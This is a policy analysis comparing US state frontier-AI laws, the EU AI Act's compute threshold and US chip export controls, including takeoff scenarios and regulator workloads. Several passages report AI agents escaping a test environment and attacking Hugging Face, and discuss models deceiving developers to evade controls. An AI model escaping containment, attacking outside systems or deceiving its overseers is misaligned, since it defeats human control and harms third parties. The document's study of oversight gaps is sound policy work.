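All three laws use the same two tests. A company or person becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards SpaceXAI's total.

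Frontier developers of any size must publish a basic report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

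The table draws on the text of the statutes, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit: 1 January 2028) |
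| Compute test | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for "large" developers | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
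| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the Attorney General |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

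These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face them.

Opposition from industry and others narrowed the first two laws. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Illinois then became the first state to require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

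### Which firms qualify today

New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that register. Until those lists are complete, any count of the firms covered is an estimate. The clearest candidates are the five labs whose compute Epoch AI tracks: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Each lab or its parent company easily passes the revenue test.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but it can be estimated from the number of chips they have. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A fifth of those, running at a quarter of their rated speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. All five developers have therefore very likely passed the threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

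Microsoft and Amazon have the revenue and their own AI labs, and they may have trained a large enough model, as may a few big Chinese technology companies. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the state's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. The state laws therefore almost certainly cover five firms, and perhaps ten in all. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly puts the number of American firms producing frontier AI at five to ten.

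These laws mostly don't cover cloud companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or uses other developers' models is not a frontier developer. CoreWeave could therefore supply the chips for a takeoff without having to report anything to New York.

### The case for regulating the firm

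Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would drop the compute test. Their sample statute, published by the Carnegie Endowment, covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't change after it ships.

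Part of their argument is that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability. In September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released o1, which does better with more time to work on an answer. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Caputo (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could see who was scaling up and roughly predict the result. Regulators lose that warning if progress comes from other sources.

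Compute is also hard to count. Legislators must decide whether to include failed runs and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. They must also decide whether to count a new model trained below the threshold using a better architecture that a regulated model discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that legislators could answer such questions, but that three states might well give three different answers. A test based on spending makes most of these questions irrelevant. It also lets a regulator address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages security systems, or hundreds of small models working together.

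The state laws are a hybrid because a company is covered once it trains one large model, but some of its duties concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss two objections. The first is that a developer could split its research budget among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, whom a rule for the biggest spenders would miss. They admit they have no very good answer, although they think the frontier would still need its own rules.

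Better algorithms could also make a spending test outdated by making research cheaper. The sample statute counts only spending on work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like ability, so a company could argue about how much of its budget had that aim. Still, spending has one clear advantage over revenue, because a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell would meet the Carnegie test but would not meet the states' test, even if it were ahead of everyone else.

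### A fast takeoff inside a covered firm

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but less fully than models it sells. The public report on a new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. For internal use, a large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must send the state its regular summaries.

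However, these duties concern "frontier models", which are only those whose own training used more than 10^26 operations. In a software-driven takeoff, a company could use better algorithms to train its most capable system with a tenth as many operations. The company would remain a large frontier developer, but its best model could fall outside the framework and the summaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about this situation, and the states' definitions do not resolve it.

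The deadlines would also be too long. An eight-month takeoff would include only two or three quarterly summaries. A company can loosen its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and a justification. In Forethought's median simulation, software efficiency would double almost three times in that time.

Incident reports are faster, but the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If agents broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the escape would count if it caused a catastrophe or physical harm. Otherwise, it would count only if the agents deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could still be disputing any of these conditions when the 72-hour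 reporting deadline passes.

An employee might warn the state sooner. California and Illinois protect staff who report a serious danger, but only those responsible for assessing or managing such risks. This may exclude the engineers who train the models. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

Even if the warning arrived in time, none of the three laws would let an official stop a training run or order a company to shut down a model. New York forbids a large developer to operate without registering, but the penalty specific to that violation is $1,000 a day, or about $243,000 over eight months, plus any unpaid fees. OpenAI plans to spend about $1 million on compute every ten minutes in 2026, so the maximum fine for a first violation would hardly deter a company that expected to win a takeoff. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Governor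 Kathy Hochul is considering emergency shutdown mechanisms for AI models that act out of control. These would help more than a larger fine, if inspectors could tell when to use them.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, makes the broader criticism that no enacted law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The states require a company to write a framework and follow it, so a company with a weak framework can comply fully. The federal government has more direct influence, at least over releases. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified. But blocking a release does not stop a company from using the model for its own research.

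The federal government could also weaken the state laws during a takeoff. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract. If the federal government hired the leading lab for a secret project, the contract could override some of the lab's duties under SB 53 when they mattered most.

### Who stays outside in a slow takeoff

Over several years, the three laws would probably miss four kinds of developer:

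- Well-funded laboratories with little revenue. These would have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but could ignore the framework, the summaries and the audit.
- Developers whose algorithms let them stay under 10^26 operations, who would have no duties at all.
- Companies that fine-tune someone else's large model. The laws add the original training to the model's total, but the definitions of a frontier developer refer to the computing power that the developer itself uses. A company that downloads a model and modifies it cheaply can therefore argue that it doesn't qualify.
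- Foreign developers with no business in these states. New York could claim authority over a Chinese model running on a computer in Brooklyn, but collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

The revenue test delays coverage even for a company that grows quickly. A company that began selling a model in February 2028 and earned $2 billion that year would not count as a large developer until January 2029. Illinois would then give it 90 more days before requiring it to hire an auditor. A fast takeoff could start and finish in that time, but the delay would matter little in a slow takeoff.

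In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. Only the legislature can change them, and that process is quick enough for a takeoff of six years.

The state laws might not last. Koonin (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to override state AI regulation, and a legislative framework that the administration presented to Congress in March 2026. A federal law could extend the same duties to the whole country or replace them with weaker ones.

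### From five firms to fifty

The burden on regulators is small so far. New York's office announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, with more to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Existing staff at the Department of Financial Services are helping. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General has since set up an AI enforcement unit. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help review the companies' frameworks.

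The next table compares the yearly work for five firms and for fifty. It assumes that each firm files quarterly in all three states, that each firm's documents take up 16 weeks of one official's time per year in each state, and that an official works 48 weeks a year. The 16-week figure is a guess. The last row shows what it would take to give every firm a resident team the size of METR's at Anthropic, which no state requires.

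| Yearly work | 5 firms | 50 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal risk, three states | 60 | 600 |
| Independent audits, Illinois | 5 | 50 |
| Officials reading documents, per state | About 2 | About 17 |
| Evaluators, at six per firm | 30 | 300 |

A shortage of qualified people would be a bigger obstacle than money, because New York and Illinois charge their administrative costs to the large developers. An Illinois auditor needs access to experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. That condition might rule out Accenture as an auditor of Anthropic, its business partner, depending on how the state interprets it. Few organisations could do five such audits well today, let alone fifty. The auditor also checks only whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so even fifty good audits would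 not show that fifty companies' models were safe.

States could at least avoid three separate reviews of the same documents. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

A law about large AI developers could cover fifty firms because most big companies already pass the revenue test. Only the compute test excludes banks, carmakers and telephone companies. Performing 10^26 operations costs about $220 million, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its rated speed. If that price halved every two years, it would be under $30 million after six. Illinois would then require an annual audit of a carmaker that trained a model far behind the frontier, but not of a laboratory that had a much more capable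 model and no customers.

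## The EU AI Act's fixed training-compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. The resulting duties fall on the model's provider, the company that puts it on the European market, wherever that company is based. The Act has no revenue test, so a laboratory with no revenue would have to comply once it released a model above the threshold in Europe.

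### What providers must do

The Act has two tiers. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations must also evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse. The risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

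Providers can show that they meet these duties by following an official code of practice. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers that follow neither the code nor a European standard must convince the Commission in some other way that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code.

The threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can exempt a model above it or designate one below it. A designation below the threshold can rest on, for example, a model's test results or number of users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, according to the text of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but the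 European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to give new reasons. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have at least three months to object.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test models itself and order providers to reduce risks. The maximum fine, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion a year, the rate Anthropic had reached by early 2026, the maximum would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the American states'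 laws. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

### How many models will cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26, the threshold the American states use, they forecast 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

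They start with all the compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate combines a historical trend of 6.3-fold with another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold and gives the forecast three times as much weight. They then assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

The last step divides this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to the next tenfold range. The simulation assumes that this pattern roughly continues, and draws models at random from each range until they have used up its share. For example, a range allotted 10^27 operations contains about ten models that average 10^26 each. Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times.

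The table gives their medians. The first three columns of counts include every model released up to the end of that year, and the last includes only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
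| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028, so the Commission would have more new models to deal with each year. The median estimates are probably a little low because the underlying database includes only notable models.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years, so the result is weaker support than it sounds.

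The forecast also depends on how concentrated AI development is. Kumar and Manning assume the largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. If it takes half, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, there could be twenty. They give more weight to low shares because they expect more developers to reach the frontier. A fast takeoff that left only one or two developers at the frontier would contradict this expectation, so the forecast fits a world in which takeoff is slow or has not started.

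Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead bases its estimates on developers' investment in the largest cluster. Its median forecast reaches 80 models above 10^26 up to a year earlier than Kumar and Manning's does, and 235 models by 2030. In its most cautious scenario, investment levels off, only one or two developers keep up, and three models a year come near the frontier. Even then, 61 models exceed 10^26 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models even when few are near the frontier, because a new model only has to match the compute of frontier models from several years earlier.

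Actual counts are harder to find for recent models. Four models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023 and about 24 by the end of 2024. A later list from Epoch AI, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models, plus 22 more that might be above the threshold. No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist, so it is unclear whether the forecast of 77 by the end of that year is on track. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of eight of the 33 models and judged them by their performance and their developers' resources, whereas the AI Office can ask the provider.

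### Models and the companies behind them

The 33 models came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other nine developers were Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The Act regulates models, but a provider can do much of the compliance work, such as securing its data centres or setting up incident reporting, once for all its models. The cost of enforcement therefore depends more on the number of providers than on the number of models. If the number of models per developer stayed at its 2025 level, the median forecast of 165 models would mean about 60 developers. But the same 12 developers could reach 165 if each released about three a year, roughly as many as OpenAI had been releasing. Epoch AI names the number of developers as a subject for future research.

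The number of models the Act covers could differ from these forecasts. Some models, particularly Chinese ones, may never be available in Europe. Kumar and Manning think it is unclear whether image and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora count as general-purpose models. Companies that modify someone else's model might become providers, which would raise the count. Developers also retire old models, so fewer than 165 would be in use at the end of 2028.

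### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Regulators could limit the number of models covered by raising the threshold as training runs grow. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) pointed out in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that this may be necessary to keep thresholds focused on the most advanced models. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would find the largest existing model and, for the next three months, cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

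Such a rule would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. It would capture 6 to 8 a year if it covered only models within a factor of about three of the largest, and 20 to 24 if it covered those within a factor of about 30.

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore have been 4.6 × 10^25 in mid-2025. Of the 25 models whose compute Epoch AI estimated, six were above that level, and all six came from the five labs whose chip use Epoch AI tracks. The eight models without estimates were OpenAI's and Google's, so counting them would not have added a developer. The threshold would no longer have covered Mistral, Huawei, ByteDance and four other developers.

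The regulator's workload would then stay about the same even as more companies trained large models. However, a company's duties would depend on how much compute its rivals used. If one lab trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and new models below that level would be exempt even if they were as dangerous as models the rule had previously covered. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which the developer might keep secret.

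Kumar and Manning note that whether a moving threshold is preferable depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from how close it is to the frontier. A fixed threshold suits the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, while a moving threshold might suit the risk of losing control of AI, if that risk is greatest with the newest systems.

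### Forty officials

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the unit at 36. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but this may be another count of the same unit. In October, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) still put the unit at about 40.

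The unit has also had trouble hiring. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A panel of 60 independent experts does support the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Suppose 40 officials each spent 48 weeks a year working only on new models above 10^25 FLOP. The 32 new models that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2026 would each get 60 weeks of one official's time, and 48 new models in 2028 would each get 40 weeks. Forty weeks is enough to read a provider's documents and run some tests.

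It is far too little for continuous supervision. Giving every provider a resident team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would take 72 people for the 12 developers in 2025, and 360 if there were 60. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, enough for 26 such teams. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs.

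So far the Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The second set concerned duties that start at 10^23 operations, so the Office is already devoting some of its time to the lower tier. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about attacks by their agents.

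Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is below the level he would like. More staff would help, but they would still depend on the labs' own judgements. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes requiring them to disclose these decisions in a standard form so that outsiders could compare them.

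### Whether training compute indicates risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to risk because the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, for example because their developers used better data.

Epoch AI has tried to estimate language models' training compute from their test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so ability and compute are clearly related. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with more than four times as much compute as it had used.

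The training compute needed for a given ability also falls from year to year. Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Over five years, progress at those rates would cut the compute needed by a factor of 19 to 4,200. The EU agreed on its threshold in December 2023. By the end of 2028, the threshold could cover 165 models and still miss others as capable as the ones that first worried legislators.

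Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations and that training GPT-5 probably took fewer. GPT-5 could have used much less compute and still exceeded the EU's threshold, but it might have fallen below the moving threshold of 4.6 × 10^25, even though it was OpenAI's best model at release. A moving threshold stays close to the largest training runs, so it is more likely to miss a developer that finds a way to make progress with less compute.

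Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use of compute thresholds. In Kumar and Manning's summary, they regard training compute as an effective first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute is easier to measure than most other inputs to AI, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results come later.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, provided the Commission can clear them quickly. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after someone notices the danger, and the filter does not help anyone notice it.

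### Too many models or too few releases

In a slow takeoff, the Act's main problem is the number of models it covers, but the Commission has several ways to deal with this. Kumar and Manning suggest either hiring more officials and reducing the burden on less risky models, or excluding some models. The Commission could, for example, keep the 10^25 threshold for a light reporting requirement and reserve the most demanding duties for models that are close to the frontier or do badly in tests of dangerous abilities. It could then keep track of small developers without needing six officials for each one. This would take several years to set up, but a slow takeoff would leave enough time.

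A fast takeoff might give the Office little to act on. The Office's duties concern models on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI's eight models on Epoch AI's list came out over a little more than two years, or about one every three and a half months. At that pace, the leading developer would release two or three models during an eight-month takeoff. If it kept its best systems for its own research, it might release none. Most of that research would also take place outside final training runs.

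Improved software could take the leader's new models below the EU's threshold as well. Because that threshold is lower than the American states', it would keep covering them for about ten months longer at the recent pace of software progress, but only about five weeks longer in Forethought's median simulation.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, which the Act generally exempts, so the attack became an early test case for how the Act applies before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the companies might challenge the Commission's reading in court. Even if the Commission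 won, its authority over an unreleased model might begin only after that model had caused harm outside the lab.

The AI Office might get some earlier warning, because a provider must notify it after learning that a model meant for release will cross the threshold. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects only its use in Europe, so a company in California could still use that model to develop the next one.

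## The US AI Diffusion Framework and chip export controls

The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot deny a company elsewhere the chips to train one. The US government often can, because American law claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration used that authority to issue the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set limits for nearly every country. The rule's main requirements never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it only in November 2026. The rule's design still gives a good idea of what it takes to cover almost every country at once.

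### Three groups of countries

The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Tier one contained 18 close US partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could import unlimited chips. Tier three contained Macau and the twenty-odd countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, which could expect a refusal. The other 150 or so countries were in tier two. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this tier put India and Switzerland alongside Yemen.

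Each tier-two country could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, the equivalent of 49,901 H100s. CSIS puts their price at roughly $1.25 billion. A government could double its allocation through an agreement with Washington. Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count against the cap, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

OpenAI alone used about 35 times one tier-two country's allocation at the end of 2025, but the cap still left room for a large training run. If a country put its whole allocation into one cluster and ran it at a quarter of its rated speed, it could perform 10^26 operations, where the rule set the frontier, in about three months. CSIS describes the aim as keeping tier-two countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The cap would have done so mainly because the leaders would have moved on to larger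 training runs.

A buyer in a tier-two country could acquire up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence if it notified the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and these chips did not count towards the national cap. This exemption for small orders spared universities and small companies a lot of paperwork. But 30 shell companies that each bought the maximum would together have held more chips than the national cap allowed.

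The framework also covered trained models. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations would require a licence for many destinations, although companies based in the United States or tier one could send them anywhere outside tier three without one. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). If open models trail closed ones by about four months, the rule would have stopped covering a closed model about four months after it reached the frontier. CSIS also thought the rule unintentionally encouraged labs to publish their models, since a tier-two lab that trained a powerful model on American chips could escape the control by releasing its weights.

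### One chip order in each tier

Suppose Nvidia receives an order for 10,000 H100s. The work involved depends on who placed it.

| Buyer | What happens | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Japan | The chips ship without a licence | Almost nobody |
| A Malaysian company without special approval | The seller applies for a licence, which BIS will probably grant until Malaysia's allocation runs out and refuse afterwards | The seller and BIS, for every order |
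| A Malaysian company with "national" approval | The chips ship without a licence, up to the company's own limit | The company and four federal departments, mostly before the first order |
| An American cloud company with "universal" approval, building in Malaysia | The chips ship without a licence if the company stays within its geographic limits | The company and the same departments, mostly before the first order |
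| A company in China | BIS presumes refusal | The seller, if it bothers to apply |

The second row describes the most burdensome case. This order would use a fifth of Malaysia's allocation, and BIS would have to keep a running total for each of about 150 countries. Malaysian companies would also compete with one another for their country's allocation.

The approvals in the next two rows were meant to replace most of these individual reviews. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that the US government had spent months negotiating chip licences for G42, an Emirati technology company, which sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment in return. US officials did not think they could repeat that for every country and deal.

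Under BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies based anywhere outside tier three could apply for national approval. An approved company could have installed about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027, none of which would have counted against the host country's cap. Applicants had to satisfy the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and show that they were cutting their dependence on Chinese suppliers, which would be difficult for a company whose network already ran on Chinese hardware.

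Companies from the United States and tier one countries could get universal approval, which came with 19 requirements, ranging from vetting staff to disposing of old chips. Holders had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and tier one countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American holders also had to keep half of their controlled chips in the United States.

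These percentages favoured the largest companies. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 7% would have let it install 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times Malaysia's own allocation. The rule formally covered 150 countries but would therefore have relied heavily on a few American cloud companies as gatekeepers. This made the rule easier to enforce, but also made it look like a plan to protect those companies.

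### Objections from chip makers and excluded states

Nvidia called the framework "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and argued that it would squander America's technological lead. Oracle had an interest in opposing it, since CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the 7% limit. But both companies also made the strategic argument that countries facing American limits and paperwork would buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

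The framework's defenders replied that China had few advanced chips to sell. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and that China was still stockpiling and smuggling in foreign chips for its own use. This reply was strong in 2025, but Carnegie conceded that American leverage might erode as Chinese production grew, so the reply gets weaker the longer a takeoff lasts.

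Excluded states complained instead about being placed in tier two, which held 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the Baltic states. Rhodium Group objected that the rule fractured the EU's internal market by putting only some EU members in tier one. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the rule as the beginning of a world order in which a small group of countries dominates the rest, and predicted that the attempt would backfire.

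Defenders answered that the caps would matter only to the few countries able to build large AI data centres. CSIS thinks this understates the damage to those few. Malaysia was on course to go from 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. At the worldwide average power use per chip, that half could power roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 50 times the country's allocation. CSIS also thinks that telling a country it probably won't win is very different from forbidding it to try, and that tier-two countries might respond to the caps by building more modest AI industries independent of both Washington and Beijing.

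But CSIS concedes that alienating these countries might be acceptable if human-level AI were only two or three years away. A fast takeoff would strengthen that argument, because the excluded states would have little time to organise an alternative.

### What replaced the framework

BIS abandoned the framework in May 2025 but kept the older licensing requirements for China and most of the Middle East. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US rules, and told sellers to be suspicious of cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

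In January 2026 the government loosened the controls on China itself. It now reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller may ship no more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, about as much compute as one OpenAI-sized lab uses, according to IFP. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so filling those orders would roughly triple China's recorded purchases. To fill them within the 50% limit, Nvidia would have to ship more than four million H200s to American customers. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the licensed shipments so far as limited.

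Chinese companies could also rent newer chips than they were allowed to buy. Remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to one estimate in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

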